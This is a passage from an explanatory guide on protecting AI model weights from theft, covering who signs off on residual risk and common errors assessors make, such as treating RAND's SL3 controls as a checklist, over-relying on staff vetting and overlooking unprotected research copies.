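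Last, someone has to sign a statement accepting the remaining risk. In a UK department, the Accounting Officer, usually its most senior official, answers to Parliament for security and may delegate decisions to named risk owners. At a lab, the equivalent might be the chief executive or a board member. The statement should describe which attacks could still succeed, what the lab would do after a theft and when the assessment expires. The signatory needs the power to pay for fixes or take the model offline. In this example, the department also needs its own signatory because it will soon hold a copy of the model.

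### Common errors and their signs

The UK government does not guarantee that the protections at any tier will hold. If the 2025 reports about Chinese access are correct, SECRET information was exposed for years while the policy was in force. People often assume that a tier's protections will hold, and a typical sign is an incident plan that covers outages and lost laptops but not a successful theft of the weights.

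Another mistake is to use a RAND benchmark as a checklist, and a completion percentage is a sign of it. RAND's 2026 guide to SL3 has 262 controls, so a lab that reports 95 percent completion is still missing about 13. The lab may be close to SL3 if these concern visitor records, but if one of them is the interface that stops researchers copying the weights, an insider can copy them and the other 249 controls may make no difference. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for weakness against another. The assessor should ask what each missing control was meant to prevent and whether something else now prevents it.

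Some labs may answer every question about insiders with the number of staff they have vetted. Vetting reduces the chance that an employee wants to steal the weights, but it doesn't limit what that employee could take or protect the employee's account. RAND describes a breach at the password company LastPass in which attackers exploited old software on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. The attack didn't depend on the employee's character. It is more useful to ask the lab what its most trusted engineer could take alone in one night, and who would notice by morning.

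The most serious mistake in protecting weights is probably securing the main store but forgetting the research copy. RAND gives examples of similar failures in other fields. A thief stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment, separate from its live service. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of a 2 TB model, because an access token allowed more access than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations.

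An assessor can often spot this problem in the lab's own diagrams, which show one heavily protected vault and no arrows to the research servers. Another sign is researchers who say the new security rules have not changed their work at all. At SL3 and above, the rules should slow them down at least a little, so they may be working from a copy that the rules don't cover. The simplest check is to ask one of them, without the security team in the room, to show where the weights for their latest experiment came from.
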